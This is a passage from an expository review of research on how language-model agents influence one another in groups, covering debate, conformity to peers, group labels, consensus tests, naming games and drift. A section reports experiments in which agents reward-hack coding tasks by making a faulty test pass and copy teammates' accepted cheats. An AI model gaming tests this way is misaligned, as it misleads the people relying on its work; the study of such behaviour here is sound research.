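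For the group as a whole, the gains and losses canceled out. A majority vote on all 4,900 questions was right 76.22% of the time after the first round. This rose to 77.35% both when the agents read their peers' answers and reasoning and when they reconsidered alone. Debate produced the right majority answer on 107 questions that the agents got wrong when reconsidering alone, and the wrong answer on another 107 that they had got right. It also used 57% more tokens than reconsidering alone. A mixed group could do better, because five copies of one model may have little to learn from one another in a single round of debate.

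Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, which tested four small open-weight models with six simulated peers. Their baseline was a mixed group, in which three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the share of correct answers that models abandoned rose from 15.6% to 62.9%. When all six were right, the share of wrong answers that models corrected rose only from 32.7% to 51.5%.

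The comparison is lopsided because the mixed group's most popular answer was already correct. Six correct peers extend that answer's lead while six wrong peers reverse it, so one would expect the wrong peers to have a larger effect. Qu and colleagues also point out that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder. Their results show that unanimous wrong peers can do a lot of damage, but not that models are in general easier to mislead than to correct.

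In a control where all six peers said they were unsure, models still changed 25.3% of their answers, ranging from 7.4% for Qwen2.5-7B to 44.3% for Mistral-7B. A model may therefore change its answer after a message from peers even when no peer recommends an alternative.

### Resistance and receptivity

An agent that ignored its peers would not adopt their mistakes, but it would not learn from them either. Hussain and Nielbo (2026) therefore use two measures in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*. *Resistance* is the share of correct answers that a model keeps when its peers unanimously give a wrong one. *Receptivity* is the share of wrong answers that a model corrects when its peers unanimously give the right one.

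They tested 23 open-weight models, each with four scripted peers, on GPQA, MMLU and SimpleQA. MMLU is an easier version of MMLU-Pro with four options per question, while SimpleQA questions have short factual answers and no options. When all four peers were wrong, models switched from a correct answer to the peers' answer on 22.8% of MMLU questions, 54.8% of GPQA questions and 71.0% of SimpleQA questions. On MMLU, the rate ranged from 1.8% for Yi-1.5-34B to 83.7% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. More accurate models conformed less, but larger models did not.

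Hussain and Nielbo had no round in which models reconsidered alone, so they checked which answers the models switched to. On MMLU, 84% of the switches were to the option the peers had named. The researchers had picked that option effectively at random from the three wrong ones, so a model that had only become unsure of its answer would have chosen it about a third of the time. The peers' answers must therefore account for most of the changes. This does not show that models were responding to peers as such, since they might follow any answer that appears in the prompt.

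Lucky guesses inflate the rates at which wrong peers reverse correct answers, because a model that guessed correctly has no basis for keeping its answer. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at correct answers that a model had kept when faced with one wrong peer. Four wrong peers still reversed 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

#### Why telling a model to resist has a cost

Researchers have proposed several instructions to make models conform less. Hussain and Nielbo tried four published methods and two of their own, with both wrong and correct peers. On MMLU, the results were:

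| Method | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 74.9% | 59.6% |
| Have one peer dissent with another wrong answer | 76.4% | 55.9% |
| Tell the model to focus only on the question and the facts | 80.0% | 53.8% |
| Tell the model it is a confident, independent expert | 79.4% | 50.1% |
| Tell the model to change only for a specific reason | 79.8% | 48.9% |
| Tell the model to reconsider the question on its merits | 82.8% | 44.3% |
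| Have the model work through the question step by step | 77.5% | 61.8% |

Every method except the last raised resistance but lowered receptivity. To see why, suppose a model knows nothing about a question and follows its peers with probability *f*. Its resistance is 1 − *f* and its receptivity is *f*. An instruction to trust itself more lowers *f*, which raises resistance by exactly as much as it lowers receptivity.

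Real models have some relevant information about most questions, so they follow correct peers more often than wrong ones even without an instruction. But the answers of four peers sound the same whether they are right or wrong. An instruction can make a model rely less on its peers, but it doesn't add information about which peers to rely on.

Asking models to reconsider a question on its merits raised resistance by 7.9 points but lowered receptivity by 15.3, so it would improve accuracy only if correct models faced unanimously wrong peers about twice as often as wrong models faced unanimously correct ones. Hao and colleagues found a similar result when they told GPT-4o not to change its answer just because others disagreed. Among the fifth of cases in which they expected the most conformity, harmful changes fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable effect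 on accuracy.

Working through a question can avoid the trade-off between resistance and receptivity because it gives a model evidence that did not come from its peers. Hussain and Nielbo divided the MMLU subjects into 20 in which a student can usually derive the answer, such as mathematics and physics, and 37 that depend mostly on recall. In the first group, step-by-step reasoning raised resistance from 70.7% to 77.9% and receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5%. In the second, it made little difference to either. They divided the subjects after noticing the pattern, which makes the result less certain, but a rater who knew nothing about the study classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way. Reasoning also did not avoid the trade-off on GPQA, where these models can seldom work out the right answer.

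### What peers say and who they are

Peers who expressed certainty were less persuasive. On MMLU, models adopted a wrong answer 18.6% of the time when all four peers said they were absolutely certain of it, compared with 22.8% when the peers simply stated it. When the peers gave a one-line reason, the rate rose slightly, to 24.9%.

A detailed argument can have a much larger effect than a bare answer. Hao and colleagues gave models a single peer with a wrong answer and varied what the peer said to support it. Adding a plausible argument about the question raised adoption of the wrong answer from 64% to 87% for GPT-4o, from 20% to 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23% to 54% for Qwen3-Plus. Vague text that only resembled an argument raised GPT-4o's rate to 78% but lowered DeepSeek's to 12%. The researchers had chosen cases in which GPT-4o seemed likely to adopt the peer's answer, so the differences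 between conditions are more informative than the rates.

The identity of the peers matters even when they say exactly the same thing. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open-weight models the answers of seven peers who all made the same mistake. Without any labels, models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. The researchers then told each model which group it belonged to and labeled the peers as members of the same group or a different one:

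| Groups | Peers from the model's own group | Peers from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and green, with no stated meaning | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |

People show the same tendency more strongly. In a 1990 study by Abrams and colleagues, which Soffer and colleagues use for comparison, people conformed 32% of the time without group labels, 58% with members of their own group and 8% with members of another group.

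The fairest comparison is between the two columns of the table, because adding labels to an unlabeled experiment also adds a sentence to the prompt. The questions and the peers' answers were the same in both columns, so the difference between the columns is good evidence of influence. It also shows that models treat their peers as more than sources of evidence. A model might have a reason to think AI systems are more or less accurate than people, but it can't infer a peer's accuracy from a color.

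A correct ally made less difference to the models than to people in Asch's experiments, where one person who gave the right answer greatly reduced conformity. An ally from the same group as the mistaken majority had no significant effect on the models. When the majority came from the model's own group and the ally from the other group, conformity rose from 16.7% without an ally to 21.4%. Most of these effects disappeared when models reasoned step by step, which also lowered conformity to unlabeled peers from 13.3% to 6.7%.

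A simple way to test for influence in a group of agents is to swap the labels and run the group again. If the agents' answers change, they were responding to one another. If the answers stay the same, the agents may still be influencing one another in a way that does not depend on labels.

### Reading others' assessments before a vote

In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) asked agents to work out why their own group had failed at a task. Each agent wrote an assessment of what had gone wrong, then voted privately on which parts of the system were to blame. In one condition, agents voted right after writing. In another, they first read a summary of everyone's assessments, including a list of the parts that more than one agent had flagged.

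The researchers tested three models on three sets of cases. In all nine combinations, unanimous votes were more common when the agents read the summary. The share of cases with a unanimous vote was between 0% and 39% without the summary and between 30% and 79% with it. For two sets of cases, the researchers reran only the vote, so the agents' written assessments were the same in both conditions. Rerunning a vote will change some answers by chance, but chance would not make agents agree so much more often, so the summary must have caused the increase. Because the summary contained both evidence and opinions, the experiment does not show which persuaded the agents.

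The extra agreement did not make the groups more accurate. Accuracy hardly changed on two sets of cases. On the third, which simulated a trading firm with 12 agents, it fell by 49 percentage points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B, and by 13 for GPT-OSS 20B.

In the trading cases, a data feed supplied company results from after the simulated date. This was odd but harmless, and most agents mentioned it in their assessments. When they voted without the summary, they usually blamed the real fault. After reading in the summary that many others had flagged the Fundamentals Analyst, the agent that used this feed, they added that analyst to their votes.

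Agents could blame several parts at once, so a group could reach the wrong verdict even if no agent dropped a correct answer. Suppose seven of the 12 agents blame the faulty part and five blame nothing. If all 12 then add the Fundamentals Analyst, it gets 12 votes and the faulty part still gets seven. Unlike people in an information cascade, these agents kept using their own information and added the group's suspicion to it. A researcher who looked only for agents that had dropped their first choice would have missed the group's influence.

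Letting the agents question one another before voting removed much of this unanimity but did not restore accuracy. In the trading cases, groups that read the summary and then questioned one another were still 17 to 35 points less accurate than groups that did neither. A divided vote is therefore not a reliable sign that the agents judged independently.

### Copying a colleague's shortcut

Agents can also copy how others behave. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in. The agents worked on programming problems, each with a set of tests that included a faulty one that correct code always failed. The instructions told agents not to work around the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty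 test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong value the test expected.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then put it in teams whose members could read a record of one another's earlier submissions, each labeled "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it failed. When the record included an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

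This comparison shows that cheating was clustered, but not how much of the clustering came from copying. The record contained whatever an agent's teammates had done, so Vaid did not choose which agents would see a cheat. Teammates worked on the same problem, and if it had an obvious shortcut, several might have found it independently.

The instructions were also a common cause of cheating. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of the agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling teams that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When team agents saw an empty record but did not receive the sentence, only 4 of 68 did. A whole team could therefore have started cheating at the same time without any member copying another.

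#### Assigning what agents see

In later experiments, Vaid wrote the record and decided which agents would see which version. These comparisons do establish influence:

| What Vaid added | Model | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accepted cheat in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| One accepted cheat in the record | GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| One accepted cheat in the record | GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |
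| A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% | 68% |
| A warning in the team chat, with the cheat unlabeled | GPT-5.6 Luna | 64% | 21% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. It was the only Anthropic model in the experiments. Vaid notes that in a study by Hu and colleagues, an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. So the ranking of models may depend on the task.

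A cheat in the record could influence an agent in two ways, by showing that the group tolerates cheating or by showing how to do it. Approval mattered, because agents copied the same code much more often when it was labeled "accepted" than when it was unlabeled or labeled "rejected". Seeing how to cheat mattered too. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats still cheated.

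The source of the code made less difference. Agents could have learned much of what they took from a teammate's cheat by seeing the same code elsewhere. In an early experiment, showing agents a working cheat with no named source raised the number who cheated from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and telling them it was a teammate's accepted work had no further effect. In another, all 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when it was presented as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 copied it when it was presented as their own earlier attempt.

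Influence can also outlast the contact that caused it. Vaid gave agents a second problem, with an empty record, in the same conversation as the first. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record both times. An investigator who examined only the second problem would find no contact between the agents and might wrongly conclude they cheated independently. The gap narrowed, with 39% cheating against 32%, when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

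#### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors, without labels. Every network contained one planted agent that always cheated and 64 planted agents that always submitted honest code. In networks where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of other agents that cheated on one problem rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across all 12 networks, the cheating rate was 44% among agents with at least one cheating neighbor and 2% among those with none.

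Homophily can't explain the last comparison, because Vaid assigned each agent's neighbors. But Vaid didn't decide which neighbors would cheat, except for the planted agents, so the figures show clustering and do not measure influence. The problem itself also made a large difference, as all 3,055 agents followed the rule on another problem.

The 11% is also too high to come from copying the planted cheater alone. Only six agents in each network were its neighbors, about 3% of the 191 that were not planted, so most of the agents that cheated in that round had not seen its code. Vaid found a likely reason in a separate experiment, which showed that seeing honest teammates fail can lead agents to cheat. When agents saw six honest teammates whose code had failed the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none in teams of the same size with an empty record.

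Given the small-team experiments, copying probably caused much of the later spread. To measure how much it contributed within a network, a researcher could compare the planted cheater's six neighbors with similar agents elsewhere in the first round, before other agents' choices affect what anyone sees. The researcher could then run identical networks without a planted cheater to measure how much cheating develops anyway.

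The effect of warnings is easier to interpret, because Vaid chose which networks got them. On the problem where cheating reached 30%, it reached 12% in networks where the honest agents warned their neighbors about the faulty test.

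## Testing whether a consensus depends on the group's starting opinions

Experimenters can also learn where an agreement came from by changing the opinions a group starts with. Suppose several agents discuss a paper and score it from 0 to 100, and an experimenter assigns them starting scores around 15 in one run and around 90 in another. If they finish near 70 both times, the agreement probably came from their *model prior*, the answer the model tends to give before it sees any peer's opinion. If they finish near their starting scores each time, the result depends on the assigned scores, which the agents may have averaged. In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, Yang (2026) developed this idea into a test.

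### How far one opinion moves another

Yang first measures how much a single agent's opinion depends on that of a *neighbor*, another agent whose opinion it can see. Opinions run from 0 to 100. Yang shows the agent a neighbor's opinion, records the agent's new opinion, and repeats this with different values for the neighbor. The *coupling gain*, γ, is the slope of the line relating the agent's new opinion to the neighbor's. If the agent's opinion rises by 4 points whenever the neighbor's rises by 10, γ is 0.4. An agent with a γ of 0 ignores its neighbor, and one with a γ of 1 adopts its neighbor's opinion.

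DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest coupling gain of five models, at 0.43, followed by Qwen3.7 Max (0.28), Gemini 3.5 Flash (0.25), GPT-5.5 (0.18) and Claude Opus 4.8 (0.15). Rewording the prompt hardly changed these values. Because Yang chose the neighbor's opinions, the slope is good evidence that those opinions influenced the agents.

The agents responded about as strongly to an impersonal number as to a peer's opinion. When Yang replaced the neighbor's opinion with such a number, DeepSeek's coupling gain was 0.50, compared with 0.47 for a neighbor in the same test. Claude's was 0.09, compared with 0.11. The agents may have been treating a peer's opinion as ordinary evidence, or drifting toward any number in the prompt. The result provides no evidence that they were responding to social pressure.

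To predict what a whole group will do, Yang uses a rule that Friedkin and Johnsen published in 1990:

*x*(*t*+1) = γ*Wx*(*t*) + (1 − γ)*x*(0)

Here *x*(*t*) is the list of the agents' opinions after *t* rounds, and *W* is a table of how much weight each agent gives to each of the others. Every row of *W* adds up to 1, so *Wx*(*t*) contains the average opinion each agent sees. An agent's next opinion is a mixture of its neighbors' current average, with weight γ, and its starting opinion, with weight 1 − γ. If its γ is 0.43, an agent that starts at 20 and has neighbors who average 80 moves to 0.43 × 80 + 0.57 × 20, or about 46. If its γ is 0.15, it moves only to 29.

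### Reading the slope and the bias

This rule leaves out the model prior. Yang therefore adds a pull of strength η toward a fixed answer, *p*, and reduces the weight on the starting opinion to make room for it:

*x*(*t*+1) = γ*Wx*(*t*) + (1 − γ − η)*x*(0) + η*p*

Suppose that every agent has the same total influence on the others, so averaging among neighbors does not change the group's mean. If *m*(*t*) is the mean after *t* rounds and *m*₀ is the mean at the start, then

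*m*(*t*+1) = γ*m*(*t*) + (1 − γ − η)*m*₀ + η*p*

Eventually the mean stops changing. Setting *m*(*t*+1) and *m*(*t*) both equal to the final value, *m*\*, and solving gives

*m*\* = (1 − κ)*m*₀ + κ*p*, where κ = η/(1 − γ)

A group's final mean is a weighted average of its starting mean, *m*₀, and the model prior, *p*, where κ is the weight on the prior. A researcher can estimate κ by starting groups at several means and plotting their final means against their starting means. The slope of the line is 1 − κ. The *bias*, or how far a group's mean moves from its start, is κ(*p* − *m*₀).

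For example, if γ is 0.4 and η is 0.3, then κ is 0.5. With a prior of 71, a group that starts at 15 ends at 43, and one that starts at 90 ends at 80.5. The starting points are 75 apart and the end points are 37.5 apart, so the slope is 0.5.

Yang interprets a slope near 1 with a bias near 0 as genuine averaging, and a slope near 0 as an artifact of the model. Both interpretations need care. For example, agents that ignored everyone and never changed their minds would also produce a slope of 1, so the researcher has to check that the agents' opinions moved closer together.

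Agents may still influence one another when the slope is 0. In Yang's formula, this influence increases the prior's share, because agents that give more weight to their neighbors give less to the opinions they were told to start with. If η is 0.2, the prior's share is 0.2 when agents ignore their neighbors (γ = 0) and 0.67 when γ is 0.7.

The slope can also depend on the number of rounds. Yang found that the GPT-5.5 and Claude agents, in debates where they changed their minds, stayed close to their most recent opinion and gave almost no weight to their first one. If such agents move a tenth of the remaining distance toward their prior each round, the slope is 0.66 after four rounds and about 0.01 after 40. Yang's groups ran for only a few rounds, so some of the slopes near 1 could come from agents that were moving slowly toward a prior.

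### How much of the Earth is covered by water?

On many questions, the model prior lies at one end of the scale. An agent that thinks the Earth is round will put its agreement with "the Earth is flat" near 0, the lowest possible value, so a group could end near 0 partly because the scale stops there. Yang avoided this problem by asking for percentages with answers in the middle of the scale, such as how much of the Earth's surface is water. If groups that start at 15 and groups that start at 90 both end at about 71, the end of the scale can't explain their agreement.

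The table gives the slopes for three such questions, with the answer that the models gave alone in brackets:

| Model | Water on the Earth's surface (71) | Water in the human body (60) | Oxygen in the air (21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Claude | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Gemini | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Qwen groups ended near 71 wherever they started. By the formula, Claude groups, with a slope of 0.07, would end at about 67 if they started at 15 and about 72 if they started at 90. DeepSeek and Gemini groups ended roughly where they began, so agents told to start at 15 ended up agreeing that about 15% of the Earth's surface is water. Each slope comes from only three repetitions, and some of the intermediate values are very uncertain.

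"Artifact" is an unfortunate word for the Qwen groups' agreement, because the groups were right. Their agreement shows little about how agents influence one another, but they were a better source of information about the Earth than DeepSeek's groups.

### Settled facts and open questions

Yang also applied the test to a finding from *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, a 2023 paper in which Chuang and colleagues simulated groups of agents discussing disputed claims. According to Yang, Chuang and colleagues attributed the groups' consensus to a built-in tendency of language models toward accuracy. Yang ran groups of four newer models on six topics, five times each.

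On remote work, social media, nuclear power and the safety of genetically modified food, each model's groups finished, on average, within 1.5 points of where they started. On the claim that the Earth is flat, the mean fell by 46 points for both Claude and GPT-5.5 and by 18 for DeepSeek. On the claim that vaccines are harmful, it fell by 28 for Claude, 27 for GPT-5.5 and 6.5 for DeepSeek. Gemini's mean hardly moved on either claim. The formula fits Claude's result on the flat Earth, the most extreme case, well. Claude's prior was about 2 and the starting points averaged about 48, so a group that ignored its starting opinions should fall by about 46 points, as Claude's groups did.

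Yang concludes that the original explanation combined two processes, averaging on debatable claims and a return to the prior on settled facts, and that the balance between them depends on the model. The new runs support this for the four models Yang tested, but they cannot establish what happened in the original simulations, which used older models. On a debatable topic, a return to a prior near the middle of the scale would also produce little bias, because groups that start on either side of it would move in opposite directions and their shifts would cancel out. The slope of about 1 is therefore better evidence of averaging on these topics than the low bias is.

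### One neighbor and a group

When six agents debated in ordinary prose, Yang found that GPT-5.5 and Claude came close to full agreement despite having the two lowest coupling gains, although a high gain might be expected to make consensus easier. Their opinions ended with an average spread of 3 to 5 points. DeepSeek, which had the highest gain, stayed divided, as did Gemini and Qwen. The spreads for these three models were 59 to 76 points.

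How far an agent moved toward a whole group after reading its written opinions was a better predictor of the final spread. Claude moved 22% of the way, GPT-5.5 moved 21%, and the other three moved 1% or less. Across 16 models, this measure had a correlation of −0.70 with the final spread, so models that moved further toward a group generally ended closer together. Mixtral 8x22B was an exception, responding strongly to a group but staying divided.

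Part of the mismatch comes from the difference between numbers and prose. When the single neighbor gave a written argument instead of a number, GPT-5.5's coupling gain rose from 0.18 to 0.35 and DeepSeek's fell from 0.43 to 0.27, which is still far above DeepSeek's response to a group that gave written arguments. In the usual mathematical models, including Friedkin and Johnsen's, neighbors' opinions are either added together or averaged, so a group that agrees must move an agent at least as far as one of its members would. Yang suggests that agents may respond to how much a group agrees and not only to each opinion in it. The evidence is limited, since the negative relationship between the two measures across 15 models could be chance (*p* = 0.07).

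To predict a group's behavior, an experimenter therefore has to measure influence in the same kind of conversation the group will have. Conformity rates from single agents facing scripted peers may predict a live group's behavior as poorly as Yang's one-to-one measurements did.

### Inventing a convention

A model prior is most useful for explaining agreement on facts. Groups also agree on conventions, such as a greeting or which side of the road to drive on, where any option works as long as everyone picks the same one. To study how conventions form, researchers use the *naming game*, in which pairs of players try to choose the same name for something.

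In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language models play a coordination game. In a typical run, 24 agents used the same model. Software repeatedly picked two at random, and each chose one of ten letters without knowing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw its own last five rounds, including its partners' choices. The prompt described a two-player game and never mentioned a larger population.

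With three of the four models, the whole population was using one letter after about 15 rounds. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement. The winning letter varied from run to run, which suggests that the agents influenced each other, as with songs in parallel worlds. But when the agents could choose from the entire alphabet, every population settled on A. Agents with no memory of earlier rounds also overwhelmingly chose A, so most of that agreement would have existed without any contact between agents.

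The researchers also recorded how an agent's choice depended on its memory. With only Q and M to choose from, a Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory chose M 50.8% of the time. After a round in which it had played Q and its partner had played M, it chose M 95.1% of the time. After the reverse, it chose Q 99.5% of the time. Agents that had matched their partner almost always repeated their letter. Copying a partner after a mismatch and repeating a choice after a match is enough to spread a convention.

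#### A preference that no agent has alone

Swapping the two letters throughout an agent's memory did not always swap its choices, as it should have if the letters were interchangeable to the model. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, chose M next 84.8% of the time. An agent that had played Q and then M, and also failed to match both times, chose Q only 45.1% of the time. By the third round, these differences had raised the overall share of M to 56.3%, and its lead grew in later rounds because agents met M more and more often.

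Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a *collective bias* because agents with empty memories showed no significant preference. They tested its strength by taking populations that had already agreed on one letter and adding agents that always chose the other. The share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 populations that had agreed on Q switched to M without any committed agents.

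That last case complicates the slope test. A Llama 3.1 population can move to M even when every agent starts on Q, so its starting point matters little, yet the model has no prior in favor of M. The agents respond to their experience in the same way, but they reach a shared answer only through contact with each other. This is herding by the definition used here, because about half the agents would have chosen Q if they had never met the others. A researcher who finds that a group reaches the same consensus whatever its starting opinions should also ask lone agents for their answers, as Yang did with the percentages.

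### Could the models have memorized the result?

Researchers have published many papers on coordination games, and language models have probably been trained on them. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue that the agents may have reproduced what they learned in training. They gave 14 models the rules of the game and asked each model ten times what the game resembled, what a player should do after a success, and how the game would end. Most of the models recognized a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. A smaller number, though still many, predicted that everyone would converge.

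Barrie and Törnberg also object that a rule in the simulation code makes later agreement on a word trivial once two agents have matched on it. Under the rule, both agents keep that word and discard their other options.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answer that this rule is a standard part of the naming game and acts only on pairs. One pair may settle on F while another settles on J, so agreement within pairs does not explain why a whole population settles on the same letter. They also asked models whether they were playing against one player or a population, and the models always answered one player. The advice for a two-player game is to keep the first letter that succeeds, but an agent that did this forever would prevent a larger group from agreeing. They add that committed minorities could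 overturn a convention and that different models developed different collective biases, neither of which looks like a memorized outcome.

The reply makes a convincing case that the agents influenced one another. Even if a model had memorized everything that game theorists have written about coordination, it couldn't use this to predict which of ten arbitrary letters its next partner will pick. It has to learn that from earlier partners. Memorized research could explain why agents copy and persist, but they would still come to agree on a particular letter through contact with one another.

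The reply shows less convincingly that the agents did more than apply a familiar strategy. An agent that had learned from a textbook to match its partners would also give way to a committed minority that it kept meeting. Convergence is also unremarkable, because simple programmed players in the standard mathematical version of the game converge in much the same way, as Flint Ashery and colleagues show in their original paper. The collective bias is better evidence, because no theory of coordination favors M over Q. However, some quirk of the training text might favor one letter in a way that appears only after certain sequences of rounds.

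Barrie and Törnberg have a stronger case against treating these populations as evidence about people. If the models were trained on descriptions of how human groups form conventions, they may resemble human groups because they learned from those descriptions. Barrie and Törnberg propose testing models on an entirely new game, but acknowledge that researchers would also need to know how people behave in it.

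### How group size changes the outcome

Collective bias matters in practice because developers usually test one agent and then deploy many. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the earlier work, studies populations of very different sizes. The researchers limited the game to two words and an agent's memory to five rounds, which leaves 1,365 possible memories. For each memory, they recorded the probability that a model would choose each word. This let them simulate thousands of agents without running the model again, and they checked that the simulations matched populations of real agents.

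In tests of four models on 11 pairs of words with social meanings, interaction could amplify a lone agent's slight preference until the favored word won nearly every time, create a preference where lone agents were neutral, or reverse an existing one. For example, a single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more usually settled on "gay". The result also depended on the model. Given "her" and "his", populations of Qwen and Phi-4 agents converged on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations converged on "his", even though single agents of all four models behaved almost identically.

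The agents picked words in a game with no context, so their choices reveal little about how a model would treat people. But the choices show that testing agents one at a time can give the wrong answer about a group, even when every agent is a copy of the same model.

Larger groups were more predictable. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" were close to neutral when alone. Among groups that reached agreement, 59.9% of those with three agents chose "African", compared with 72.0% of those with 10, 98.1% of those with 100, and practically all of those with 1,000. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents, for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White". For a few combinations of model and word pair, the result never became certain. For example, large Llama groups often failed to agree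 on either "old" or "young".

In a small group, a few chance choices at the start can fill everyone's memory with the same word before any bias has much effect. In a large group, chance choices of the two words roughly cancel out, and small asymmetries in how agents respond to their memories determine the result. Groups of 1,000 therefore all end the same way, although their agents are no more independent than those in groups of three.

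All the agents in a population in this study used the same model, and any agent could meet any other. Populations that mix models, or that limit each agent to a fixed set of contacts, might behave differently.

### Separating chance from bias

When a small group settles on one option, a researcher needs to know how often chance alone would produce the same result. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) provides a null model. It is based on an idea from population genetics called genetic drift, in which a gene variant with no advantage can spread to a whole population by chance. Tanaka calls the equivalent among agents *memetic drift*.

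In the model, each agent has a probability of using each of several labels. At every step, a random speaker picks a label according to its probabilities, and a random listener moves a fraction α of the way toward it:

listener's new probabilities = (1 − α) × old probabilities + α × the label it heard

Suppose α is 0.2 and a listener is equally likely to say "dog" or "cat". If it hears "dog", its probability of saying "dog" rises from 50% to 60%. If it then says "dog", whoever hears it also becomes more likely to say "dog". One arbitrary choice can grow into a consensus this way, even though no agent initially preferred "dog" or had any evidence for it. The randomness comes from having to say a single word. If agents could send their exact probabilities, a group in which everyone began at 50% would stay there.

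Without any bias, a label's average share across many runs stays constant. When listeners copy completely (α = 1), every run ends in unanimity, so a label that starts with 30% of the population must win 30% of the time. The slope test could be misleading here too, because the mean final share equals the starting share, just as it would if agents had averaged their views. Since no single run ends at 30%, a researcher should look at the individual runs as well as their mean.

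Tanaka then adds a slight bias. Each time an agent speaks, the odds of one label are multiplied by *e*^*h*, where *h* is a small number. With two labels that start out equal, the probability that the favored label wins is approximately

1 / (1 + *e*^(−Γ)), where Γ = *mNh*/α

In a group of *N* agents, each speaker sends *m* labels at a time, *h* is the bias toward one label, and α is how strongly agents react to each message. When *h* is 0.01, an evenly balanced agent says the favored label 50.25% of the time. With that bias, and with α at 0.2 and *m* at 1, the favored label wins about 60% of the time in a group of eight, 73% in a group of 20, and more than 99% in a group of 100. Chance and bias matter about equally when *N* is near α/(*mh*), which is 20 here. If agents react more strongly to each message, the group must be larger before a given bias takes over.

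GPT-4o behaved broadly as predicted. When groups of eight chose between "dog" and "cat", the winner varied from run to run, while groups of 800 consistently chose "cat". Tanaka also tested GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 with meaningless five-letter labels in groups of 2 to 32. The time to reach agreement grew roughly with the square of the group's size, as predicted, though each data point comes from only five runs. A later version of the work, *Memetic Drift in Multi-Agent LLMs*, adds a more realistic task in which agents choose among plans for a city budget.

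Tanaka's formula does not fit every game. Flint and colleagues found 72.0% for "African" in groups of 10 and 98.1% in groups of 100. If Γ rose in proportion to the number of agents, the result for groups of 10 would imply more than 99.9% in groups of 100. Their agents received points for matching, and their bias changed with their memories, whereas the formula assumes a constant bias.

To use the null model, a researcher would run the same group many times and at several sizes. If each option's share of wins is about the same as its starting share of the group, chance is enough to explain the results. If one option wins more often than that, and the excess grows with group size, something besides chance is favoring it. That could be a shared bias or, on a question with a right answer, good evidence, so ruling out drift does not show that the group reasoned well.

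### Running published experiments under stricter rules

A researcher's own instructions can also produce agreement. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) proposes six standards for simulations of human groups and applies them to 576 studies from 350 papers. The name is an acronym of the standards:

| Principle | What it requires | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or values | 85.4% |
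| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents actually do | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents remember earlier rounds | 83.5% |
| Minimal-Control | The prompt does not push agents toward the expected result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | The models cannot tell what the experiment is about | 37.7% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data on real people | 36.1% |

Only 14 of the 576 studies clearly met all six criteria. To check for unawareness, the researchers gave each study's instructions to six recent models, which correctly identified the purpose 65.2% of the time. Models also judged whether the prompts steered the agents. GPT-5.6 Terra judged that 72% of the prompts did, compared with 27% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, so the Minimal-Control figure is only a rough estimate.

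The researchers then repeated five published experiments with the problems removed. In a simulation of fake news, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, a tendency to believe what fits one's existing views. Without that sentence, the share of agents who believed the news fell from 56.1% to 32.8%. Yang found that two communities of agents with opposing views normally closed about half or more of the gap between them, but did not close it at all when told to show confirmation bias. In both cases, an instruction that every agent received was a common cause of the group's behavior.

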